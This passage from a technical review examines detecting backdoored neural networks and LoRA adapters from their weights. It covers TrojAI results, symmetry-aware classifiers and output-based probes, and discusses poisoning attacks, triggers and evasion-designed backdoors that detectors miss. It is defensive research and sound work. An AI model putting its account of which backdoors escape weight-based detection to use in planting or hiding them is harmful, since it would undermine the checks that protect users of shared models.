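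Many tests outside the leaderboard were even narrower. In *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, Hossain and Oates (2022) trained 450 networks to read handwritten digits, half of them poisoned. Every poisoned network had the same backdoor, a white patch in one corner that made it read a 0 as a 9. Their weight-based detector reached an AUC of 0.91 on 50 held-out networks, but the test included no other triggers or targets.

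### A linear classifier in six rounds

Huster and colleagues applied one method to six rounds, whereas rival teams generally tailored theirs to each round. They trained a separate classifier for each architecture, in four steps:

1. If the networks come from a shared reference model, subtract the reference model's weights from each network's weights.
2. Divide each weight tensor by its standard deviation.
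3. Keep the 25 tensors that best predict the label on networks left out of training, and from those the 1,000 weights whose individual AUC is furthest from 0.5.
4. Train logistic regression on these 1,000 numbers.

Subtracting the same reference from every network matters because of the division that follows. Subtraction alone can't make the two groups easier to separate with a linear boundary. Suppose the weights in a tensor have a standard deviation of 1 and fine-tuning moves them by about 0.01. Without subtraction, dividing the tensor by its standard deviation changes almost nothing. With subtraction, only the movements remain, and dividing by their standard deviation gives them the same overall size whether fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.01 or 0.02. In a collection whose poisoned networks had extra training, this would hide how far the weights had moved, but not differences in direction.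 Subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10 and from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15.

A detector that selects 1,000 weights from millions is likely to pick some that separate clean from poisoned training networks only by chance. With 50 clean and 50 poisoned training networks, the AUC of an uninformative weight varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Among 10 million independent uninformative weights, the 1,000 most extreme would all have an AUC above 0.72 or below 0.28 by chance. Discarding tensors that fail on left-out networks reduces the problem, but Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training networks.

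The table gives AUCs on the hidden test networks, for the basic method and for a version that sorts each tensor's values by size.

| Round | Task | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | Pretrained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | Pretrained | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
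| 14 | Reinforcement learning | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | Pretrained | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | Random | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

In most rounds other than round 13, a linear classifier did about as well as the best specialised methods. Huster and colleagues chose the basic version because it performed most reliably on TrojAI rounds, so these scores may be slightly inflated.

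A detector can also rank networks well without producing usable probabilities. In round 16, the basic method had an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, the same as giving every network a 50 percent chance of being poisoned (ln 2 ≈ 0.69).

### What sorting keeps and what it removes

Sorting discards the position of every value in a tensor, so if a detector succeeds on sorted tensors, the distributions of values are enough for the task. Huster and colleagues tested the effect of sorting on round 11 and on networks from the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 (TDC22), a separate competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. TDC22 supplied 250 labelled networks for each of four image tasks, all trained from random weights.

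| Collection | Architecture and task | Unsorted AUC | Sorted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDC22 | Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| TDC22 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| TDC22 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TDC22 | Vision transformer, traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11 | MobileNet, street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11 | ResNet, street scenes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11 | Vision transformer, street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

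A tensor with four values shows why sorting can help so much. Suppose every clean network has the values −1, −1, 1 and 1, and every poisoned one has −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, in random order. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Flipping all the signs in either set gives another equally likely arrangement, so any weighted sum of the four positions is distributed symmetrically around zero for both kinds of network. A linear classifier on the unsorted values therefore has an AUC of exactly 0.5. After sorting, the last value is 1 in every clean network and 1.41 in every poisoned one, so a linear classifier can separate them using that value alone.

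In this example the poisoned values differ only in the shape of their distribution. The sorted detector also divided each tensor by its standard deviation, so it couldn't use a tensor's overall scale. Its AUC of 1.00 on the CIFAR-10 networks must have come from finer details of the distributions, such as their averages or extreme values.

Sorting can have the opposite effect on fine-tuned networks, which probably keep much of the order of their shared reference model. If poisoning changes two weights by 1 and −1, while clean training changes them by −1 and 1, the unsorted changes separate the networks perfectly. Sorting turns both pairs into −1 and 1, which removes the difference. The sorted AUC of 0.80 on the round 11 ResNets suggests that the distributions carried much of the information but not all of it.

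A drop after sorting shows only that positions mattered. The lost information may not have been about behaviour, because the poisoned networks' training recipe could also produce a consistent direction of change.

The round 11 results are also hard to reconcile. The sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the leaderboard, but in the results by architecture, sorting reduced the AUC to between 0.80 and 0.94. Huster and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Round 15 is better evidence that sorting can do harm, because sorting lowered the leaderboard score there from 0.97 to 0.81.

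Training from random weights doesn't always make sorting necessary. The unsorted detector was perfect on the CIFAR-100 networks and in round 14, although neither set started from pretrained weights. It may have relied on output layers, whose units have a fixed order. It may also have detected a shift in the average weight, which doesn't depend on the order of the weights. If poisoning raised each of 1,000 independent weights by 0.05 standard deviations, their sum would distinguish poisoned from clean networks with an AUC of about 0.87.

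### New triggers from the same builder

Huster and colleagues also trained 400 networks from random weights on Fashion MNIST. Some poisoned networks responded to a checkerboard, which changes an image only slightly in total, and others to a watermark, which changes any single pixel only slightly. They trained the detector on networks with one trigger and half the clean networks, then tested whether it could distinguish networks with the other trigger from the remaining clean ones.

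| Architecture | Trained on | Tested on | Unsorted AUC | Sorted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The sorted detector evidently hadn't just learned the pattern of one trigger. It may have learned to detect an effect that both backdoors cause. But the same researchers built all the networks on the same data, so any difference between their clean and poisoned training recipes would have carried over to the new trigger, and the detector may have learned that difference instead. Changing the trigger can separate these explanations only if the recipe also changes or was matched between clean and poisoned networks.

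### The failure in round 13

In round 13, the hidden networks had different triggers from the training networks and came from a different distribution. All seven versions of the linear detector scored between 0.51 and 0.56. The basic version was often confident and wrong, and its cross-entropy was 1.14, worse than if it had given every network a 50 percent chance of having a backdoor.

The change in distribution is the most likely cause of the round 13 result, as Huster and colleagues conclude. Neither the task nor the small number of training networks seems sufficient to explain it. Round 10 also used object detectors, and its AUC was 0.96. Round 13 supplied about 40 training networks per architecture, fewer than the method usually needs, but round 15 supplied about as many and its AUC was 0.97.

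The detector may have failed for reasons other than having learned a confound. The new triggers may have left different traces in the weights, so even a detector that had learned a real symptom of the old triggers would have failed. Or the clean networks may have changed so much that the learned boundary no longer applied. Testing the old triggers on networks from the new distribution, and the new triggers on networks from the old one, would distinguish these two possibilities.

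The only method with an AUC above 0.8 in this round used a form of trigger inversion. Trigger inversion tests the network's behaviour and depends less on what poisoned weights usually look like.

### Larger networks

Reese and colleagues report that the TrojAI teams' detection techniques that worked on image networks often failed on language networks, and that adapting them took considerable work. The linear method of Huster and colleagues is a partial exception, because they reused the procedure across architectures but trained a new classifier for each one.

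Weight analysis also became much less effective on large, complex networks, where Reese and colleagues say the signs of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a backdoor raises k of a layer's n weights by δ. The layer's average weight rises by kδ/n, while its random variation between networks is about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single weight. The size of the signal relative to the noise is

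kδ / (σ√n)

If a backdoor needs the same number of weights in a layer 100 times larger, its signal across the whole layer is ten times weaker. A detector that examines only the affected weights avoids this dilution, but it has to find them among 100 times as many candidates, so more unaffected weights will look affected by chance.

Round 9 offers some evidence about size. It combined three language tasks with three architectures, which left only about 23 training networks for each combination. Huster and colleagues added the organisers' released test networks to the training set and obtained an average AUC of 0.77 on the separate holdout networks. On question answering, the hardest task, the detector did better on two simpler architectures, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa. They think this supports the idea that a backdoor is easier to hide in a network with spare capacity, but the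 three architectures differ in too many ways to establish it.

Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models. There are too many possible inputs to search for the trigger, and a trigger may be an abstract concept with no fixed wording.

### Detectors for small add-on updates

Much recent work examines a smaller object, the LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a language model's weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update:

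ΔW = BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices B and A have a width, or rank, of 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. People share adapters through public repositories, so an attacker can upload a poisoned one. The adapter contains only the change from the reference model, so a detector needs no separate subtraction step.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for updates in which one direction dominates, which they expect of backdoored models because a backdoor connects a single trigger to a single response. The largest singular value makes up 80 percent of the total in an update with singular values 8, 1 and 1, but only 40 percent in one with 4, 3 and 3. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, the detector computes this share, the largest singular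 value, the norm, the entropy of the singular values and the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme. It then applies logistic regression to the resulting 20 numbers.

For each of three model families, the researchers trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each. None of the detectors made a mistake. But with only 50 test adapters of each kind, a detector's true miss rate and false alarm rate on adapters like these could each still be as high as about 6 percent.

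The test adapters came from different samples of data than the training adapters, but the attacks used the same two triggers, a rare token and a short phrase, at the same poisoning rates. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets behind the clean adapters but not those behind the poisoned ones. If the poisoned adapters came from a narrower selection of data, the detector could have learned to recognise that difference.

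The detector can't be measuring what an adapter does, because reordering the rows of an update can break the adapter's function without changing any of the five statistics. It would still flag a poisoned adapter after such a reordering had disabled its backdoor.

The detector may nevertheless rely on a symptom of the backdoor. The researchers took the strongest direction in one of the updates, translated it into the model's vocabulary and looked for the backdoor's output word among the top 20 tokens, recording a rank of 21 if it was absent. The average rank was 21 for clean adapters and 20.35, 9.59 and 4.75 at poisoning rates of 1, 3 and 5 percent. Because this trace matches the attacker's output and grows stronger with the poisoning rate, it is almost certainly an effect of the backdoor. At the 1 percent rate, however, the word was usually missing from the top 20, but the detector made no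 mistakes on a test set that covered all three rates. At that rate it must have used other signs, which might be symptoms or confounds.

### Statistics that work on one reference model

The statistics that best reveal a backdoor seem to depend on the model family. Of the five statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used, kurtosis was the best single one on Llama (an average AUC of 0.98), the share of the largest singular value was best on Qwen, and entropy was best on Gemma. The difference between backdoored and clean adapters also sometimes reversed direction from one family to another. The researchers therefore need a new set of labelled adapters for each family.

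*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports an especially clear case of a detector failing on other models. On adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, the spread of the norms across an adapter's matrices perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters. Longer training probably doesn't explain this separation, because every adapter had at most 200 training steps and poisoning only added examples to the same clean dataset. The AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.65 on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, where the random seed affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. On a small Llama model the AUC was 0.56, although the average of the norms still separated the adapters perfectly.

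The size of the drop is uncertain because the samples were small. The larger Qwen model had only four clean adapters, and the Llama comparison used six adapters in total. Still, a perfect score on one model clearly didn't predict the score on another.

Changing the rank instead made the threshold fail. The threshold chosen at rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, although at both ranks the statistic still gave every poisoned adapter a higher value than every clean one (an AUC of 1.0). Since an adapter's files state its rank, a user can choose a separate threshold for each rank.

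Lelle also built a behavioural detector, which places phrases before the model's input and looks for unusual changes in its answers. Its threshold carried over to the larger Qwen model and to Llama. On the original model, it caught 83 to 87 percent of poisoned adapters with no false alarms, even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger. But one of its two measures did not transfer to another kind of trigger, failing when none of the phrases resembled it.

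### Attacks missing from the training set

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) introduced PADBench, a much larger collection of 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters. Its detector passes the full updates of two kinds of attention matrix to a convolutional network. When the training and test adapters had the same kind of backdoor, the detector's AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every dataset and attack. The paper also reports that the detector can detect attacks it was not trained on.

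Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) examined that claim in *Z-PEFT* by training detectors on one attack and testing them on another. Their own detector computes 16 statistics, mostly from singular values, for every attention head in every layer, and feeds them to logistic regression. The table gives this detector's AUC on adapters for classifying news articles. The attacks' triggers are a fixed sentence, rare words, a particular sentence structure, and a biblical style.

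| Trained on | Tested on sentence | Tested on rare words | Tested on structure | Tested on style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.999 | 0.829 | 0.917 | 0.882 |
| Rare words | 0.903 | 0.998 | 0.776 | 0.894 |
| Sentence structure | 0.880 | 0.601 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Biblical style | 0.952 | 0.872 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

The detector was almost perfect on the attack it had trained on. Its AUC averaged 0.87 on the other attacks, compared with 0.82 for the detector of Sun and colleagues. Scores on the training attack did not predict this drop. The detectors trained on sentence structure and on style both scored 1.000 on their own attack, but 0.601 and 0.872 respectively on the rare-word attack.

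The drop must come from features specific to an attack or to its batch of adapters, because a confound shared by all the poisoned adapters would have carried over from one attack to the next. The remaining AUC of 0.87 may reflect a symptom shared by several backdoors, or a shared confound. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because all the adapters come from one benchmark.

Training on three attacks and testing on the fourth raised the average AUC to 0.94. Compared with the average over all the single training attacks, the AUC rose for all four targets, most for rare words, from 0.77 to 0.93. Pitzalis and colleagues find no overall gain because they compare with the best single training attack for each target, which also averages 0.94. The average over all the single attacks is the fairer comparison, since a user can't know in advance which training attack will suit an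 unknown target.

Training on more varied adapters didn't always help. The researchers also trained a detector on adapters from several datasets, with various attacks and ranks. On new adapters of the kinds it had trained on, its AUC was 0.999. When they left one attack that makes a model produce toxic text out of the training set, the detector's AUC on that attack was 0.635, even though the training set included a related attack on the same source of data. With the attack included, the AUC was 1.000. The reported accuracies are less informative than the AUCs, because the researchers set the threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test set, which a user wouldn't know.

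Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a simpler version of an earlier detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which scored an average of 0.48 on unseen attacks. This version reduced each adapter to five numbers instead of 20. It did poorly even on attacks it had trained on, with an AUC of 0.41 for sentence structure, so it seems to have found almost no usable signal in these adapters. The result therefore doesn't show that the earlier detector's perfect scores failed to transfer.

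### A detector trained without backdoors

A detector that never trains on backdoors can't learn the difference between a builder's recipes for clean and poisoned networks. In the second half of *Weight Oracles*, Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about a small transformer's weights, such as whether some units were dead or certain attention matrices were unusually large, rather than to label networks as clean or poisoned. None of the roughly 4,400 training networks had a backdoor. Some were ordinary, and others had harmless abnormalities, including added noise, amplified matrices and an association between one token and one class.

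At test time, the model answers 13 questions about a network, and each suspicious answer raises the network's score. The AUC of 0.93 for the standard attack came from 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks. The AUC was 0.81 on an equal mixture of four attacks. The next table compares the model with two fixed statistics, the total norm of the weights and a measure built from the attention matrices that the standard attack tends to amplify.

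| Attack | Total norm | Attention statistic | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in first position | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Trigger in last position | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Weaker backdoor | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| Designed to avoid detection | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The attention statistic worked well when the backdoor passed through the attention matrices. It was near chance when the trigger was in the last position, because that backdoor largely bypasses those matrices, and no better than chance on the weaker backdoor, which often works only part of the time. In this comparison, the language model was slightly worse than the statistic on the standard attack and much better on the other two attacks.

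The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. If the mixed test also had 50 backdoored networks, each attack supplied only about a dozen of them, and an AUC near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.08. Kabra and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.752 for the attention statistic on the standard attack, without explaining why it is lower than the 0.927 in their comparison.

Training on harmless abnormalities removes one source of confounds but doesn't make the model infer behaviour. Most of the questions are about weight statistics. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that their model detects "statistical correlates of backdoors rather than the backdoor mechanism itself", and attribute its lower score on last-position triggers to a rule about one pathway.

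Kabra and colleagues also trained a detector starting from the model that had learned to simulate small transformers. This raised the AUC on the standard attack from 0.889 to 0.974, but reduced it to 0.566 for last-position triggers and 0.496 for weaker backdoors. The overall AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.73. Learning to calculate with weights therefore didn't teach the detector to recognize what backdoors do in general. They suggest that a detector would have to carry out parts of the network's computation while examining it, which theirs doesn't do.

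### When a symptom becomes a shortcut

A detector that relies on symptoms is using a shortcut if its user wants to know whether a network has any hidden trigger, because it will misclassify networks that have a trigger without the symptom or the symptom without a trigger. Using a reliable symptom is legitimate if the user only wants to know whether the network was backdoored by a familiar family of attacks.

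A backdoor may lack the symptom, as with the last-position triggers. An attacker can also try to hide the symptom, a case that neither Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues nor Pitzalis and colleagues tested.

A harmless network may also have the symptom. Kabra and colleagues trained their model to recognise amplified matrices and dominant tokens in networks without backdoors, and their score counts such answers as suspicious, so it would presumably flag many of those networks. They compare backdoored networks with clean ones but report no AUC for backdoored networks against harmless abnormal ones. That AUC would show whether the model can distinguish a backdoor from other abnormalities, which matters in a repository with many unusual but harmless models.

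Some networks have no clear label. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" Trojans, weaknesses that a network acquires by learning a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit them as they would a planted trigger. If a weight detector flags such a network, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm, although the warning may be useful to the user.

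Changing who builds the models should help separate symptoms of a backdoor from confounds. A symptom may disappear when the attack changes, but it should remain when another team plants the same backdoor in the same kind of network. If the signal is a confound, it should remain when the same team changes its attack and disappear when another team uses a different recipe. The tests on Fashion MNIST and PADBench changed the attack but not the builder, while round 13 changed the triggers and the distribution together. In the missing experiment, two teams would independently produce clean and poisoned adapters for the same reference model, with the same trigger, rank and target. If a detector trained on one team's adapters failed on the other's, its original accuracy would probably have come from the first team's recipe.

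## Designs meant to make a weight classifier read function

If weight statistics predict the labels in a model collection, ordinary training won't stop a classifier from using them. Some designs make certain statistics unavailable to the classifier, and others add losses or examples on which the statistics fail. Most of these designs were meant to raise accuracy, and few were tested to see whether they reduced reliance on statistics.

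| Design | Cues it excludes | Examples of cues that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry under reordering of hidden units | Arbitrary positions | Mean, variance, norm |
| Symmetry under rescaling as well, in ReLU networks | Raw norm of a weight matrix | Share of positive weights, output biases |
| Training on equivalent copies | Roughly those excluded by the matching symmetry | Statistics that are equal in all copies |
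| Extra loss on the base model's outputs | None for certain | All weight statistics |
| Classifier that receives only outputs | Anything that doesn't affect those outputs | The base model's confidence |
| Training on copies with a broken function | Weight statistics used alone | Statistics combined with signs of damage |

### Symmetry under reordering

Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, built a classifier whose prediction stays the same however a base model's hidden units are ordered. Zhou and colleagues developed similar layers in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* and extended them to convolutional networks. Kofinas and colleagues (2024) treated the base model as a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight. Every node collects information from its neighbours by the same rule, so the numbering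 of the hidden units doesn't affect the result.

The simplest of Navon and colleagues' layers takes the n biases of a hidden layer and returns n new numbers. An unrestricted linear map would need n² coefficients, or 256 for 16 units. The equivariant version needs two:

b′_i = a₁b_i + a₂ Σ_j b_j

With a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1/3, the layer subtracts the mean, so the biases (1, 2, 6) become (−2, −1, 3). Swapping the first two biases swaps the first two results and changes nothing else. If the next layer averages the absolute values, it returns 2, the average distance of the biases from their mean. Two layers are therefore enough to measure spread.

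Reese and colleagues describe how a TrojAI team derived symmetric functions from general ones. A second-order function of three inputs has one constant, three coefficients for the single inputs and a 3 × 3 table of coefficients for their products, 13 in total. If the output must be the same for every order of the inputs, the three single-input coefficients have to be equal. So do the three coefficients for squares, and the six for products of different inputs. This leaves four:

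f = a + bS + (c₀ − c₁)Q + c₁S²

where S is the sum of the inputs, Q is the sum of their squares, c₀ is the coefficient for squares and c₁ is the one for products of different inputs.

For three inputs with sum S and sum of squares Q, the mean is S/3, the variance is Q/3 − (S/3)² and the norm is √Q. Up to second order, a symmetric function of the inputs has the form a + bS + c₀Q + c₁(S² − Q), so it can depend only on their mean and variance. It equals the variance when a = b = 0, c₀ = 2/9 and c₁ = −1/9. Permutation symmetry stops a classifier from relying on arbitrary positions, but the classifier can still use mean, variance and norm as a shortcut because they don't depend on position.

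A classifier that ignores the order of hidden units can still use more than weight-distribution statistics, because reordering the units moves each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. Suppose each unit has one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v. Apart from the constant, the symmetry allows eight terms up to second order: Σu, Σv, Σu², Σv², (Σu)², (Σv)², ΣuΣv and Σuv. All but Σuv are weight-distribution statistics. Σuv depends on which u belongs to which v, and in a network with one input, one output and no activation function, it is the slope of the function the network computes. Training determines which terms the classifier uses, and layers that calculate sums directly may make the statistics particularly easy to learn.

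Too much symmetry can remove information about the function. A classifier that ignores row order in each matrix separately, without tracking the matching change in the next matrix, can't recover Σuv. The TrojAI team concentrated on properties of single weight matrices, such as eigenvalues, because an attacker can easily reorder a network's units. A classifier limited to such properties can't detect a permutation that breaks the network's function. But the team also designed its networks to accept a base model's activations or its confusion matrix, which do reflect behaviour. The confusion matrix counts how often the model mistakes one class for another.

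Eigenvalues may still be useful for detecting backdoors. In TrojAI's round 13, a different team's pipeline reached an AUC of 0.75, while the linear detector of Huster and colleagues performed close to chance. The pipeline combined eigenvalues with many other weight features, so its result can't be attributed to the eigenvalues alone.

Navon and colleagues prove that, with suitable coefficients, their architecture can approximate running a base model on a given input, but they don't prove that training finds those coefficients. Their experiments compare accuracy and don't test for reliance on statistics. In later tests, other permutation-symmetric classifiers could rely heavily on them. In the experiment by Cha and colleagues, the accuracy of a classifier that ignored the order of the units fell almost to chance when rescaling changed the weights but not the function.

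### Symmetry under rescaling

*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) added a second symmetry to the graph approach, the rescaling of ReLU units. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor q and dividing its outgoing weights by q leaves the network's function unchanged. Doing this to every unit in a layer multiplies the norm of the layer's incoming weight matrix by q. A classifier with this symmetry must give the same answer for every q, so it can't use the raw norm.

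A classifier can ignore the scale of a unit's weights by dividing them by their norm. The weights (3, 4) have norm 5 and become (0.6, 0.8), and so do (30, 40). Some features inside the classifier must still grow with the unit's weights, so that their scale cancels correctly against that of the next layer. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) explains that multiplying such a feature by a quantity that ignores scale gives another feature that grows with the weights in the same way.

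Rescaling hidden units by positive factors leaves several statistics unchanged. It doesn't change the sign of any weight, so the share of positive weights in each matrix stays the same. This could matter for backdoors, since an attack that increases the weights in the target class's row may also make more of them positive. The output biases also stay the same, because rescaling applies only to hidden units. In the collection of Unterthiner and colleagues, the decision trees relied heavily on the last layer's biases, and a classifier that respects both symmetries could do the same.

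Image classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which ignores any constant added to all the scores. Raising every output bias by 5 therefore changes the average output bias but not the probabilities. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that neither their weight classifier nor the ones they compare it with accounts for this.

Accounting for rescaling symmetry also wouldn't remove the confound of training length from a backdoor collection. If extra training increases the weights in two successive layers by 10 percent, the product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights grows by 21 percent. Rescaling can shift this growth between the layers but can't cancel it. The growth changes the network's outputs, so even a classifier that reads only the function could detect it.

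For tanh and sine units, the only available factor besides 1 is −1. Multiplying by −1 reverses the weights' signs but doesn't change any norms, so when the classifier reads these networks, it can still use the norm but not the share of positive weights.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested their classifier on the convolutional networks of Unterthiner and colleagues, separately for each activation function. The table gives Kendall's τ for predicted accuracy.

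| Base models | Statistics baseline | Best with reordering symmetry only | Best with both symmetries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 0.914 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 0.914 | 0.934 | 0.943 |
| SVHN, ReLU | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| SVHN, tanh | 0.844 | 0.862 | 0.874 |

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues prove that rescaling can't change their classifier's predictions, so the classifier can't rely on raw norms. On ReLU networks, it still did at least as well as the classifiers that could use them. Raw norms were therefore not essential for predicting accuracy in this collection, although other statistics that rescaling leaves unchanged may have taken their place, a possibility the researchers didn't test.

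The SVHN results also weaken earlier evidence that full weights are much more informative than statistics. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* reported 0.931 for its best classifier on this collection, compared with 0.843 for the baseline, but here the same family of classifiers reached only 0.864. Splitting the collection by activation function may explain part of the difference, though it hardly changed the baseline's score.

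### Training on equivalent copies

Researchers can train an ordinary classifier on several equivalent copies of each base model instead of building a symmetry into the architecture. Atkinson's reordered copies greatly improved accuracy on new networks. The benefit was smaller in Navon and colleagues' experiments, where each base model was a neural field storing one image and the classifier had to recognise the digit or item of clothing in it. Reordered copies raised a fully connected network's accuracy from 17.6 to 29.3 percent on MNIST and from 19.9 to 22.8 percent on Fashion-MNIST. The architecture with built-in symmetry reached 85.7 and 67.1 percent.

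Training on reordered copies does not discourage rules based on weight statistics, which are the same in every copy. It may even encourage them, because it penalises competing rules that work only for some orders, and some of those rules may have used real information about the function.

Rescaled copies vary the norms. When Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained three permutation-symmetric classifiers on ReLU networks with random rescaling, τ fell from 0.919 to 0.847, from 0.927 to 0.891 and from 0.901 to 0.886. They suggest that effective copies are hard to design because the scaling factors have no upper limit. The classifiers may also have depended on norms and failed to find a good replacement. The researchers' own classifier scored 0.928, so the remaining information was sufficient in principle.

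Testing the classifiers on both original and rescaled networks, before and after this extra training, would show whether they had come to rely less on norms. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues report only accuracy. For neural fields with sine units, where the copies differ only in sign, the extra training raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 1 to 4 percentage points in all four classifiers they tried.

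Navon and colleagues also trained several neural fields on each image, starting from different random weights. These networks store the same picture but aren't reordered copies of one another, so their weight statistics can differ too. Using ten networks per image instead of one raised the symmetric classifier's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 67.1 to 75.1 percent. Training on these networks discourages the classifier from relying on statistics that depend on the starting weights, but not on those shared by all networks from the same training recipe. The extra networks also add training examples, which might have improved accuracy for other reasons.

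### Adding a loss on outputs

In *Structure Is Not Enough*, Meynent and colleagues changed what an autoencoder has to reproduce. Their baseline compares the reconstructed weights with the originals. The new version also runs both networks on the same images and compares their outputs:

L_B = (1/2kn) Σ_j Σ_i ‖f̂_j(x_i) − f_j(x_i)‖²

where f_j is one of k base models, f̂_j is its reconstruction and x_i is one of n images. The images need no labels, because the reconstruction has to match the original network's outputs, right or wrong. For each batch of base models, Meynent and colleagues drew 256 images from the data on which those models had been trained.

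The extra loss is used because equal errors in two weights can have very different effects on the output. Suppose both weights are off by 0.1, and the output changes 10 times as fast as the first weight but only 0.1 times as fast as the second. The two errors count equally in the loss on weights. But the first changes the output by 1 and the second by 0.01, so the first counts 10,000 times as much in the squared loss on outputs.

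| Measure | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with original, loss on weights | 50.0% | 31.9% | 35.9% |
| Agreement with original, both losses | 87.0% | 59.6% | 65.8% |
| R² for accuracy, loss on weights | 0.742 | 0.890 | 0.957 |
| R² for accuracy, both losses | 0.886 | 0.947 | 0.969 |
| R² for generalisation gap, loss on weights | 0.347 | 0.700 | 0.465 |
| R² for generalisation gap, both losses | 0.368 | 0.785 | 0.529 |

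The reconstructed networks behaved much more like the originals, although their weights were hardly any closer. On EuroSAT, the average distance between the weights grew from 41.4 to 43.6. The code also predicted accuracy and the generalisation gap better, but most of these improvements were small.

High agreement between a reconstructed network and its original is weaker evidence of a behavioural representation than it seems. Two networks that are each right on 90 percent of images must agree on at least 80 percent of them, even if the autoencoder encodes nothing about their individual mistakes. The best networks in the SVHN collection reach 91 percent accuracy, so an autoencoder could score well by always producing a typical good network. Meynent and colleagues noticed that reconstructions tended to be more accurate than the originals. A useful test would compare each reconstruction's agreement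 with its own original to its agreement with other networks of equal accuracy.

Removing the loss on weights left the loss on outputs and a contrastive loss, which encourages similar codes for reordered copies of a network. Agreement on CIFAR-10 was then 11.8 percent, close to chance for ten classes, yet the R² for accuracy was 0.893, about the same as the baseline's. A model can therefore predict accuracy well but reproduce behaviour poorly, as the baseline did, even when it is trained to reproduce behaviour.

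Reconstructions trained with images of random noise performed close to guessing. Photographs from another dataset worked fairly well for the CIFAR-10 networks, which recognise similar objects, but poorly for the house-number and satellite-image networks. Computing the outputs increased the training time from about 4,400 to 8,300 seconds, but the new version was still better when Meynent and colleagues halved its number of training rounds.

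For backdoors, the extra loss would have to use images that include the trigger. A poisoned network and its clean counterpart can give almost identical outputs on ordinary images, so the loss would do little to make the codes reflect the difference. Meynent and colleagues don't test whether their codes rely less on weight statistics. A suitable test would be to apply a function-breaking permutation that changes a base model's accuracy, then make a new prediction from the permuted model's code.

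### Running the base model

A classifier can avoid weight statistics altogether by never seeing the weights. In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024), Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues run the base model f on k inputs, p₁ to p_k, and give the classifier C only the outputs:

ŷ = C(f(p₁), …, f(p_k))

Any edit that preserves the function also preserves this prediction, so reordering and rescaling don't need separate tests. Training adjusts the inputs along with the classifier. In the simplest version, it adjusts each pixel or coordinate independently, and the learned inputs are no better than random ones. On Fashion-MNIST neural fields, accuracy was 85.6 percent with 128 random points and 80.8 percent with 128 learned points.

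Kahana and colleagues blame overfitting. In their method, ProbeGen, one generator produces all the inputs, each from its own short code. The generator has several layers but no activation functions. For image classifiers, the layers are convolutional, which favours inputs with some local structure. The next table compares ProbeGen with the other designs on the neural fields of Navon and colleagues.

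| What the classifier receives | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened weights | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| Flattened weights, with reordered copies in training | 29.3% | 22.8% |
| Weight statistics | 39.8% | 41.8% |
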